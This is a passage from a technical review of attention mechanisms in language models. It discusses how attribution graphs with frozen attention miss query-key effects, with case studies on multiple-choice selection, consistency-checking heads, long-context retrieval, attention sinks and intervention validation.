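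Ameisen and colleagues then searched by hand and found three features that seemed to be active on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were important, and the researchers conjectured a mechanism with four steps:

1. The model copies the information "this is option B" from the label to "1945".
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active at "1945".
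3. A query at the last token matches this feature, so some heads attend to "1945" and copy the information about B.
4. That information makes later heads attend to the "B" label.

The mechanism goes through "1945" because that token comes after both the question and the label, so it can store the letter together with whether the answer is right. The label can't store whether the answer is right, because attention only runs backwards and the answer comes after the label.

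Ameisen and colleagues also suggested that a binding identifier might link the label to "1945", which would let the last token attend directly to the label. The two accounts differ mainly in what the queries and keys contain, so the frozen graph couldn't distinguish between them.

### "Correct answer" features in the keys

Kamath and colleagues returned to this question with QK attributions. A fairly small set of heads carried the relevant edges, and "correct answer" features in the keys raised these heads' attention scores. The key features interacted with a query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question, and with the constant bias term. This suggests that the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model has to pick an option.

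To test this, the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features in the keys of option B. In two further versions, they also added the features to the keys of option A or option C. These edits changed Haiku's answer by altering the keys and not the letters, which is good evidence that the features determine which option the heads copy.

The experiment is less precise about where the selection happens. Each edit covered every token from the start of one option's text up to the start of the next option's text, so the edit to option B also covered the label "(C)". The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the fourth step of the conjecture, in which later heads find the "B" label.

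The same features matter on more than one question. In informal notes from November 2025, Anthropic reports a test of Haiku on 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. The heads that select the answer had higher attention scores on the correct options. In one of these heads, the features for "correct answer" and for needing a multiple-choice answer interacted far more strongly than the average of 1,000 random feature pairs. However, when the prompt stated a harmful purpose, other feature pairs and some unexplained error terms also affected the heads' scores, and Haiku often chose the wrong option.

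QK attributions did not explain how Haiku knew that 1945 was correct. In the graph, the "correct answer" features seem to depend on features at "1945" that represent the end of World War II, together with features for the same event in the question. Error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so Kamath and colleagues could not trace this step further.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied this kind of question before attribution graphs existed, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They examined Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, using MMLU. This benchmark has roughly 16,000 four-option questions on subjects from school biology to accounting.

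Choosing the right letter turned out to be a separate skill from working out the answer. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla got 26% right when scored by the letter it chose, about the same as guessing, and 32% when scored by the text of the answers. The largest version got 68% by letter and 65% by text. Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, likewise warn that a model may be able to work out the right answer but have difficulty selecting its letter. They identify the option a model ranks highest from the query-key scores of what they call select-and-copy heads.

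Lieberum and colleagues focused on six topics where the largest model did well. They measured how much each component directly raised the logit of the correct letter relative to the other three. Out of thousands of components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive effect. When they replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a question with a different correct letter, the model mostly gave the second question's letter.

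Two kinds of head do most of the selecting:

- Content gatherers attend from the last token to the text of the correct answer and bring information about it to the last token.
- Correct-letter heads use that information in their queries to attend to the matching label, and then copy its letter.

A frozen graph would include the copying of the letter but omit the link from the content gatherers to the correct-letter heads' queries. One content gatherer, head 18 of layer 24, acts mainly through this link, so its total effect on the answer was much larger than its direct effect.

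To find out what the correct-letter heads match on, Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into its average over many prompts and its deviation from that average:

$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + \delta_q \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \delta_k + \delta_q \cdot \delta_k .$$

The first two terms are the same for all four labels, so they can't distinguish between them. The third would be large if the heads always used a general query for "the correct label" and the correct label's key matched it. But only the fourth term contained much information about which label was correct. The query therefore specifies a particular label, such as the second one.

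This seems to conflict with the general preference for correct answers in Haiku, but the two studies examined keys at different tokens. The keys in Chinchilla were at the labels. These come before their answers, so they generally can't be marked as correct, while tokens after an answer can be.

Three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to reproduce the correct-letter heads' effect on the answer. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. If the tetrahedron were regular, a query pointing at the B corner would have a cosine similarity of 1 with B's key and −1/3 with each of the others. The real queries were less neatly arranged than the keys, which may reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer.

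The obvious interpretation of these three dimensions is "place in the list", but the heads seem to represent place partly in a general way and partly in a way specific to A, B, C and D. Changing the separators between the options or moving the labels to different token positions made little difference, which fits a general representation. But when the researchers replaced the letters with random ones such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions accounted for only a third to a half of the improvement in the model's predictions. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the model did badly and these heads hardly attended to the labels at all.

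Later work on other models also points to attention. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to trace the prediction of a specific answer symbol to attention in a few middle layers.

### When the question comes after the options

A "correct answer" feature can't explain how a model answers some multiple-choice questions. If the options come before the question, the model can't determine which one is correct while it processes them. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* makes this point and adds an example where the question comes first. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't determine whether the first option is correct until it has processed the second.

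The post's author also tested Llama 3 models on prompts with the question before or after the options. Some models did well in both formats. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, got 98.6% of easy science questions right with the question first and 91.8% with it last. In each of three combinations of model and task, nearly the same heads supplied most of the direct effect on the correct answer in both formats. The author infers that both formats probably use the same main mechanism, which therefore can't be a "correct answer" feature.

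The argument about order is sound, but the evidence from the heads is weaker. A correct-letter head could copy the label in both formats while receiving its query from a different source in each. The list of heads would look the same because it ranks them by direct effect, which doesn't measure their queries or keys. The author acknowledges that a "correct answer" circuit might use the same heads or act indirectly. Changing the "correct answer" features in the keys, as Kamath and colleagues did in Haiku, would be a better test. Their result applies to a prompt with the question first and gives no evidence that Haiku would use the same features if the question came last.

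### Judging a statement: the yellow banana

The next case has no list of options to copy from. Kamath and colleagues told Haiku to answer yes or no and asked, "The color of a banana is yellow?" Haiku answered "Yes". When they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered "No".

When the model judged statements about the colour of bananas, the researchers traced "Yes" back to "correct answer" features, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. They traced "No" back to features for false statements, which received input from a feature for discordant statements. They found no clear evidence that the model recalled that bananas are yellow and then compared that with the stated colour, though one might expect it to.

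In both graphs, further tracing led to features on the "banana" token, some about bananas and others about nouns in general. The mix differed slightly between the prompts, but the difference did not explain why one led to "plausible" and the other to "discordant".

The two prompts are identical up to the colour, and a token can't attend to later ones, so every feature on "banana" has the same activation in both and can't explain the difference, which must arise later. Kamath and colleagues found it by recording which heads carried each edge. A set they call concordance heads carried the edge in the yellow prompt, and a different set, the discordance heads, carried it in the red prompt.

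Suppose there is one concordance head, which adds 5 to the "plausible" feature when it attends fully to "banana", and one discordance head, which adds 5 to the "discordant" feature when it attends fully to "banana". Each feature is active only if its input exceeds 1.

| | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance head's attention to "banana" | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Discordance head's attention to "banana" | 0.1 | 0.8 |
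| Input to the "plausible" feature | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Input to the "discordant" feature | 0.5 | 4.0 |

Each frozen graph would show one strong edge from "banana", with a value of 4, but the feature it leads to would differ between graphs. The colour determines which edge appears, but the graphs don't attribute this to the colour because it acts through the queries. Either head can attend to "banana", and the result depends on which one does.

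The heads' scores came from colour features in the query and banana features in the key. Yellow and banana together raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores. Red and banana did the opposite. The heads then turned what they copied from "banana" into a signal that the property was plausible or that the statement was discordant.

Even without features, the QK matrices also show this pattern. Their eigenvalues tended to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue means that the same signal at both tokens raises the score, and a negative one means that it lowers the score.

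### Flipping the verdict

Kamath and colleagues tested this account on the yellow prompt by editing only the query inputs of these heads, adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one. The concordance heads then attended less from "yellow" to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and Haiku answered "No". The prompt still contained "yellow" and the features on "banana" were unchanged, so this is direct evidence that the answer depends on attention.

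Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer, and using several heads strengthened the effect. Turning "No" into "Yes" with concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" with discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads might each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear clash is enough to reject it. For example, you can tell that 24 × 4 isn't 1,023,331 without working out the product. This explanation is plausible, but they did not identify the separate checks.

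The same heads seem to check arithmetic. Haiku answered "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" when the 5 became a 6. The concordance heads attended more strongly from "23" to the second number in the correct sum, and the discordance heads did so in the incorrect one. The query contained features for numbers separated by an interval of 5, which matched a "5" in the key and clashed with a "6".

Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model worked out the sum and compared it with 23. It seems to have detected that 18 and 23 are five apart and checked whether the number added to 18 was 5. The evidence is weaker than in the banana example because it consists of attention patterns and attributions, and the researchers reported no intervention on the sum.

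### The opposite of "petit"

The choice between heads also matters in the French prompt that Haiku completes with "grand", the opposite of "petit". The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features. The researchers suspected that special heads reverse the meaning of what they copy, but the graph couldn't show whether such heads existed or what made them active.

Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carried these edges. The "opposite" features in the query helped direct these heads to "petit", and suppressing those features made Haiku predict synonyms instead. Features for adjectives in the key also helped direct the heads to "petit", and suppressing them had a similar but smaller effect.

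### The answer-selection head on other text

Labels such as "concordance head" describe what a head did on a few prompts. Kamath and colleagues don't expect the heads to play only those roles on other prompts. Luger and colleagues checked this for one of the Haiku heads that select multiple-choice answers, using examples from ordinary text.

None of the examples on which the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. In one, the model was classifying the sentiment of a text, and another was a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key contained a feature that marked some content as relevant, and the query contained a feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content. The head then copied the marked content. Luger and colleagues describe the head's general role as helping the model repeat earlier context by identifying what it is about to mention.

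The features were completely different in each example, so the head might still have been doing several separate jobs. To check, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix mapped to a similar direction. The features they found also marked relevant content, but in other settings, and they are almost at right angles to one another in the residual stream. Different query features were also aligned in this way. The head's queries, keys and outputs also formed one continuous cloud, whereas those of the line-width head, which also handles years and long words, formed separate clusters.

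Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single, broad function, though they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and their description of the function isn't precise enough to test, since "relevant content" could cover almost anything a model repeats.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

Luger and colleagues studied another middle-layer head whose function was hard to guess from ordinary text. It attended mostly between places, people and teams, but to ones that did not match. For example, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

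The researchers therefore wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in one country, when one is in another. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

They then compared the head's queries for countries with its keys for cities, after subtracting the average query and the average key:

| Comparison | Mean cosine similarity |
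|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other countries' cities' keys | +0.01 |

A country and its cities point in somewhat similar directions in the residual stream, and the head's query and key matrices reverse this similarity. The head singles out the foreign city by lowering the scores of the cities that belong to the country, rather than by matching the foreign city. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

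The softmax then converts the scores into attention weights. If four cities score 2 points less than the foreign one, and the head attends to nothing else, the foreign city gets 65% of the attention and each of the others gets about 9%. As in the "Sally" example, the foreign city can get the most attention entirely because of the other cities' scores.

### Tracing attention to the word "a"

The head's behaviour on ordinary text was still not fully clear. In one passage, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. The top feature pair in the QK attribution was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key.

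The passage, about a trip to Zambia, had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian non-profit organisation. Luger and colleagues found another head that attended from "a" back to "Chikumbuso" and wrote Zambian features at "a". This is K-composition, as in induction. Someone reading only the tokens could not have told why "a" mattered.

When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10. Both results fit same-set suppression. But the median for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27. Suppression can explain why Zambia is below that median, but not why Ivory Coast is so far above it.

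Other examples didn't fit the pattern either. Some had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

### How far to trust a label from one prompt

A label given to an attention head based on one prompt is most reliable as an explanation of that prompt, especially if changing the features in the head's queries or keys has the predicted effect. Such changes did have the predicted effect for the "answer-selection head" on the World War II question. But it would be misleading to use the label to predict when the head is active, or to assume that disabling the head would affect only multiple-choice questions.

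The concordance and discordance heads worked as expected on statements about a colour and a sum. This suggests a general check for consistency, but two kinds of statement can't establish how general it is, and neither could many examples of one kind. The 98% result for cities shows that "odd one out" is a very good label for the head on sentences built to that pattern, but the label explains only some of the head's behaviour in ordinary text.

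## Retrieval from long contexts

When a model answers a question about a long document, an attention head at the last token may have to pick out a few keys from tens of thousands. Because more attention to one key leaves less for the others, a full explanation has to cover why all the other keys received less.

Suppose the right token has a score of 10 and 10,000 other tokens have scores of 0. The right token then gets

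$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 10{,}000} = 0.69$$

of the head's attention. With 100,000 other tokens it gets only 0.18, although no score has changed. To keep its share at 0.69, its score would have to rise by about 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in the number of other tokens.

A few tokens with scores close to the right token's can reduce its share of attention as much as a great deal of irrelevant text. One token with a score of 8 receives as much attention as 2,981 tokens with scores of 0. If ten of the original 10,000 tokens had scores of 8, the right token's share would fall from 0.69 to 0.36.

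Longer texts also tend to contain wrong tokens whose attention scores are closer to the right token's. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) argues that the highest competing score rises as the number of candidates grows, even if the right token's score stays the same. For example, if the competing scores followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the highest would typically be about 7.7 among 10,000 tokens and 8.8 among 100,000.

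A frozen graph would show the result of this competition but not the cause. If full attention to the right token added 4 to the answer's logit, the token's edge would be 2.8 with 10,000 other tokens and 0.7 with 100,000. In the longer text, each of the other tokens gets a weight of about 0.000008, so pruning would probably remove their edges. The reader would then see a weak edge from the right token but not the other tokens that weakened it. Breaking down the right token's score wouldn't help, because the score is 10 in both texts.

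### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that copy information out of long texts. They used needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which they hid a sentence (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model a question that only the needle answers. In one test, the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in a San Francisco park.

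A head counts as copying a token if the model is writing that token and the head's largest attention weight is on the same token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies in this way, averaged over about 600 tests per model with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens.

About 3–6% of the heads in each model scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, while 45–73% scored zero. Masking the top 50 heads, around 5% of the total, brought every model's needle-test score below 50. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect.

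The masking results show that the models need these heads. This locates where the token is selected but doesn't explain why that token is selected. The retrieval score identifies heads by where they attend, and masking a whole head can't show what in the question made it attend to the needle.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses this definition, but it covers only literal copying. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measured how much attention a head gives to the relevant passages while the model reads the question. For a question with tokens $q$ and relevant passages with tokens $D^*$, the head's score is

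$$\frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in D^*} A_{ij}.$$

One study selected retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B using just 70 questions about long chat histories. Masking the top 32 made the model fail the needle-in-a-haystack test almost completely. Masking the top 32 under the older definition caused a much smaller decline. Only 8 heads were in both sets, so which heads count as retrieval heads depends heavily on the definition.

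The newer score also only locates the heads. Zhang and colleagues say they lack a complete understanding of the mechanism that makes them effective.

Attending to the right passage may not be enough to answer a question. Zhang and colleagues used certain attention heads in a model to select five passages from a book, then gave the model only those passages to judge a claim about the book. The heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model found 94.6% of the relevant passages, nearly as many as the 98.2% found with a 70-billion-parameter model. But the small model's accuracy was 24.4%, compared with 74.1% for the large one. The small model's main difficulty on this task probably comes after retrieval, where a frozen graph might be more useful.

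### Heads that filter a list

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to explaining why a head attends to one token rather than another. The researchers gave Llama-70B a list of items followed by an instruction such as "find the fruit". At the last token, certain heads in the middle layers attended to the item that met the condition.

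The researchers recorded these heads' queries on a prompt that asked for a fruit, then inserted them into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle. The heads attended to the fruit in the new list, and in 86.3% of cases the model ranked that fruit above every other item. The new list's keys and values had not changed, so the transplanted queries must have caused the switch.

They then repeated this experiment but also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of cases. Together, the two experiments explain the choice of token by showing that the query contains the condition and each key contains the properties of its item. Transplanting the query still worked in 80% of cases when the first list contained no fruit, so the query doesn't simply carry the answer from the first prompt.

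The 79 heads found this way are less than 2% of the model's heads. When Sharma and colleagues let these heads attend only to the start-of-text token, accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly fell to 22.5%. Doing the same to 79 random heads left accuracy at 99.6%.

The same heads also handled some other conditions:

| Condition | Cases in which the transplanted query selected the matching item |
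|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| A person's profession | 83.6% |
| A landmark's country | 57.6% |
| A person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4.1% |

These heads evidently select by meaning, not by sound. If the question comes before the list, the model can instead filter the list by checking each item as it processes it and marking the ones that match. Transplanting queries then has almost no effect.

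To test for such marks, the researchers replaced the activations on each item with activations from other prompts, chosen so that only one item came from a prompt whose condition it met. When the question came first and the activations were replaced in early-to-middle layers, the model consistently chose that item, even though it matched neither the original question nor a second question whose activations the researchers had transplanted to the end of the prompt. When the question came last, the marks had little influence.

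A frozen graph would omit how the heads select "peach", whether the question comes first or last. If the question comes last, the word "fruit" affects the selection through the heads' queries. If it comes first, the graph might show how "fruit" helped mark "peach", but not how that mark later attracted attention through the key.

Sharma and colleagues used short lists, however. The transplanted queries still worked in nearly 80% of cases when the list contained seven wrong items, but this is little evidence about competition among thousands of tokens.

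### Filler and close rivals

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tries to separate the effects of length and competition in five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Liu kept the text's length and the statement's position fixed, and filled the rest with either neutral material or similar statements about randomly chosen nouns.

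In texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96–100% of the time with neutral filler but 11–21% of the time with competing statements. Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave a different code for the same noun. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models answered correctly 97–100% of the time without such a statement and 25–52% of the time with at least one.

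But if a text gives two codes for the river, answering with the second one isn't clearly a retrieval failure. The experiment is better evidence about how models choose between matching statements than about how they fail when there is a single right answer. Statements about other nouns did little harm, although Liu could measure their separate effect only in the shorter texts.

Liu also measured how much attention eight heads in each model gave to the right statement. That attention explained 35–58% of the variance in how much probability the right answer lost, while length explained 2–8%. The evidence is correlational, because Liu did not intervene on attention. The measurement also doesn't explain what gave the rival statements their scores.

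Hiding tokens from attention can itself lower accuracy, which confounds tests of competition. When Liu hid neutral filler from Qwen2.5-1.5B but kept the remaining tokens' positions unchanged, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell by 46 percentage points. The same filler did not lower accuracy when the model could attend to it. Liu suggests that accuracy fell because hiding the filler leaves long gaps between positions, which the model never encountered in training.

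In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled texts of up to 128,000 tokens with passages that were on the topic of a question but didn't answer it, mixed with either repeated filler or random Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell most sharply when they added the first few related passages. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, 58% of the total drop in accuracy occurred as the proportion of related passages rose from 0 to 10%.

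They then measured attention scores in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Repeated filler scored about 7–10 points below the passage with the answer, but related passages scored only about 2–3 points below it. The average gap between filler and related passages was 5.83 points, so a token in a related passage gets about $e^{5.83} \approx 340$ times as much attention as a filler token. If related passages make up 10% of the distractors, they get about 97% of the attention to distractors.

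These figures are approximate because Gao and colleagues averaged the scores over each passage, while the softmax gives extra weight to the highest-scoring tokens. Comparing the score of the passage that received the most attention with the scores of the others partly explains why the filler received so much less, but it doesn't identify the features that made the related passages score almost as high.

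These failures probably have causes besides competition for attention. In another test, the researchers shortened the text from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens by removing only random passages, keeping about 26,000 tokens of related ones. Accuracy improved about as much as when they mainly removed related passages, though it should have improved little if related passages take most of the attention. Random passages may compete more strongly than repeated filler, which could account for some of the improvement.

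### Attention sinks

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies attention dilution as the main bottleneck for retrieval from a million tokens, and suggests that attention sinks may help reduce it. An attention sink is a token, usually the first one, that gets much of a head's attention when nothing else in the text is relevant. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it can't attend to nothing, but attending to a sink leaves it almost inactive because the sink typically contributes little to the output.

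Wu and colleagues found that when models invented an answer to a needle-in-a-haystack test, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. In other errors, the heads attended to the wrong part of the text. These failures need different explanations, one for why the needle didn't draw attention away from the first token and one for why another part of the text did.

Even when a head does leave its sink, there are two ways this could happen. Suppose a head can attend only to a needle or a sink:

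| | Needle's score | Sink's score | Attention to the needle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head stays on its sink | 3 | 6 | 0.05 |
| A feature raises the needle's score | 9 | 6 | 0.95 |
| A feature lowers the sink's score | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |

If full attention to the needle adds 4 to the answer's logit, the frozen graph's edge from the needle to the answer has a weight of 3.8 in each of the last two cases. The sink contributes nothing to the logit, so it has no edge to the answer. The graph therefore can't show whether the needle's attention score rose or the sink's fell, or which feature caused the change.

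Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, trace the signals that hold heads on their sinks. They start with a quantity called relative attention. For a query at position $d$ and a key at position $s$, it is the key's score minus the average of the other scores:

$$S_{ds} - \frac{1}{d-1} \sum_{j \neq s} S_{dj}.$$

Because this is linear in the scores, they can divide it among the earlier components that contributed to those scores. On the indirect-object task, they attribute attention sinks in GPT-2 to signals at the attended token, and those in Gemma-2 2B to signals at the attending token. This helps explain the choice of token, at least on short prompts.

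Relative attention would be less informative in a long text, because an average over thousands of tokens can hide a single token that scores almost as high as the right one. In the opening example, the right token has a score of 10 and 10,000 others have scores of 0. If one of those other scores rises to 10, the right token's attention falls from 0.69 to 0.41, but its relative attention falls only from 10 to 9.999.

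Some models don't need a token as an attention sink. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* notes that the gpt-oss models have a built-in mechanism that absorbs unused attention. With this mechanism, the weights on the tokens can sum to less than one, and the standard graph has no node for the remainder.

### The size of the graph

The number of possible edges in an attribution graph grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, because features on each new token can receive edges from features on all earlier tokens. With the roughly 100 active features per token that Ameisen and colleagues report, a 100-token prompt has 10,000 feature nodes and about 50 million pairs of nodes, while a 100,000-token prompt has 10 million nodes and about 50 trillion pairs. Not every pair can have an edge, since the source must come before the target, but the number of possible edges grows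 at a similar rate.

Explaining attention as well would add many more terms. If each attention score involves 10,000 feature pairs, one head's scores between the last token and 100,000 earlier tokens involve a billion pairs.

Researchers limit the size of their graphs. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses graphs of Gemma-2-2B-IT to judge whether generated code is correct. It skips prompts longer than 550 characters and keeps at most 8,192 feature nodes, enough for about 80 tokens with 100 features each. Shortening a long document until its graph is manageable would not solve the problem, because it would remove many of the tokens that compete for attention.

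No published attribution graph appears to cover retrieval from tens of thousands of tokens. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) probably came closest in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, where they built graphs of Llama-3 8B answering questions from several retrieved passages. They held attention fixed and combined the features at each token into one node. For each of three question sets, they compared 500 correct answers with 500 incorrect ones.

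The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and spread influence more evenly over the tokens, while those of incorrect answers concentrated it on a few. This difference could help detect errors, but it doesn't explain them. A graph might be concentrated because the heads attended to the wrong passage, but the graph would not show why they did.

Guo and colleagues also conclude that the question has too little influence when the model gives a wrong answer. But their graphs leave out the question's effect on the attention heads' queries, which may be the main way the question affects retrieval.

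## How much of a circuit lies in the attention pattern

Attention clearly decides the answer on some prompts, but this doesn't tell us how much frozen graphs leave out in general. No published study appears to give a general percentage. One difficulty is that the question could be about any of three quantities, which need different experiments:

- the change in an intervention's effect when the model recomputes its attention patterns instead of keeping them fixed;
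- the share of a circuit's edges that enter the queries or keys of attention heads;
- the share of a behaviour that a researcher can reproduce by transplanting only the attention patterns from another run.

Even on one prompt, the share of a feature's effect that freezing attention hides varies from feature to feature. In the two-token example, removing the feature that supplies the attention score for "Sally" lowers the logit by 2.45 if the model recomputes attention, but has no effect if the pattern is frozen. Removing the value features lowers the logit by 3.52 in both cases.

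### What the original validation could detect

Ameisen and colleagues held attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments, so the experiments could not detect any effect that comes from changes in those patterns. Two statistics that look like general evidence for the graphs have the same limitation.

The first is the rank correlation of 0.72 between features' influence in the graph and the effects of removing them. To remove a feature, the researchers used what they call constrained patching: they computed the changed MLP outputs once, for three successive layers, and fixed those layers' outputs at the computed values. They say generally that attention stayed fixed during perturbations, which presumably includes this test.

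Suppose a feature affects later features only by changing where an attention head attends. Its influence in the graph is zero. Its measured effect is also zero because the experiment freezes attention, so the test would count this as agreement. If the model recomputed attention, the effect could be large while the influence stayed at zero. The correlation would then probably be below 0.72, but this experiment can't show by how much.

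The second statistic is the cosine similarity between the effects of a perturbation in the local replacement model and in the original model. The researchers perturbed one token position at a time by adding a feature's encoder direction, adding a random direction or changing an earlier feature. They then subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones in each model. One layer later, the differences in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4.

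According to the appendix, attention was frozen in both models here. The 0.8 therefore measures how well the transcoder imitates the MLP layers when both models use the same attention patterns. Even so, the two models diverged considerably over later layers. The researchers suspect that the effect sizes don't match because the local replacement model doesn't recompute normalization.

In one test, the full replacement model computed its own attention patterns instead of using frozen ones. At best, it matched the original model's next token on half of the test prompts. Some of its failures may have occurred because transcoder errors changed where heads attended. Repeating the test with attention patterns copied from the original model would show how many. But even a perfect match without copied patterns would not mean that the graphs explain attention, because the replacement model still uses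 the original model's heads to compute it.

Fixed attention might also help explain why the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, rather than to zero, to change an output. They suggest that their interventions capture the relevant mechanisms only partly. If a feature normally helps direct attention, an intervention that keeps attention patterns fixed misses that part of the feature's effect. Rerunning the interventions with attention recomputed would test this explanation.

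### Interventions in later work

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to intervene on features with the open-source library that Hanna and Ameisen used for Qwen-3. The default, iterative patching, recomputes later features as the effect of a change spreads. Constrained patching and direct-effects patching limit this spread.

These options control how the features respond, but they don't determine whether attention patterns also respond. If a paper reports only "iterative patching", readers can't tell whether its results include effects through attention.

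Hanna and Ameisen ran the same intervention with a model's other features free to respond and with them frozen. They studied Chinese measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread" and depend on the noun that follows. On ten prompts, they suppressed the features for the noun the model was planning to write and activated those from another prompt. With the other features free to respond, the model switched to the measure word expected for the new noun in up to 52.2% of cases. Freezing the other features roughly halved the effect, so much of it must have run through those features. Hanna and Ameisen did not vary whether attention could respond, but comparing frozen and recomputed attention in the same way would show how much of an effect runs through attention.

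Their rhyming experiments come closer to measuring how much of a circuit lies in the attention pattern. When a Qwen-3 model writes the second line of a couplet, features active near the end of the line seem to make some heads attend to the end of the first line. The heads then copy information about its sound. The researchers took couplets that each model had rhymed correctly and suppressed these features while the model wrote the second line again. For every model larger than 0.6 billion parameters, rhyming accuracy fell from 100% to below 20%.

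They also recorded the attention patterns with the features suppressed, which shows that attention was not frozen. In each model, they picked the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most. Then, without suppressing the features, they moved those heads' attention from the end of the first line to the first token of the prompt. Accuracy was 20–30% higher than when they suppressed the features, but still far below 100%.

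If the 20–30% means percentage points, moving attention in five heads reproduced roughly 60–80% of the drop in accuracy. This is probably the closest thing to a measured share for a generated text, but it isn't the share of the features' effect that runs through attention. It could be too high, because moving all of a head's attention away from a token may be a larger change than the features normally cause. It could also be too low, because the features may affect heads outside the chosen five.

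### Compensation by other heads

Besides adding the effects that freezing leaves out, recomputing attention can make an intervention weaker, as Kamath and colleagues found. When they stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating "Sally", they needed to edit fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect if they froze the attention patterns of all the others.

| Heads whose attention patterns can change | Result of editing the keys at "Sally" |
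|---|---|
| None | No effect, because keys act only through attention patterns |
| Only the edited heads | Fewer than half as many edited heads are enough |
| All heads | Roughly 3–10% of the model's heads need editing |

The researchers attribute the difference to compensation by heads in later layers. Suppose the edited heads normally add 5 to the logit for "Sally", and later heads add an extra 3 when the edited heads stop. The logit falls by 2 if the later heads can respond, but by 5 if their attention patterns are frozen.

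The drop of 5 measures what the edited heads contributed on the original prompt, while the drop of 2 measures what would happen if they stopped contributing. Freezing every pattern, as in the original validation, would give an effect of zero, which measures neither.

The result comes from a footnote about one prompt, and Kamath and colleagues left a fuller study for later. They report how many heads are needed but not how large each head's effect is, so "fewer than half" can't be converted into a share of the logit.

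### Counting edges into queries and keys

A frozen graph has no edges into queries or keys, so it can't be used to measure what share of a circuit's edges enter them. Measuring that share requires a circuit found by patching. In the indirect-object circuit of Wang and colleagues, two of the three main links between groups of heads act on queries or keys.

Two thirds is the share one would expect by chance, because two of the three possible links between any pair of heads enter a query or key. An edge count is informative only if it differs from this baseline, and three links are far too few to show a difference. The share would also fall if the count included edges into MLP layers or the logits, even though the heads would work the same way.

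Counting edges also gives the same weight to a link that reverses the answer and one that barely matters. Weighting each edge by its patching effect would help, but the weights could not be read as shares of a total because query, key and value effects overlap. The count depends on the threshold for keeping an edge and on how the model was trained, since sparse post-training can greatly reduce the number of heads involved.

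Automated searches that treat queries, keys and values as separate inputs already produce the data for a better estimate of the attention pattern's share of a circuit. Papers that use these searches could report the total effect of the edges into queries and keys at several thresholds, and the same total for randomly chosen edges.

### Transplanting attention patterns

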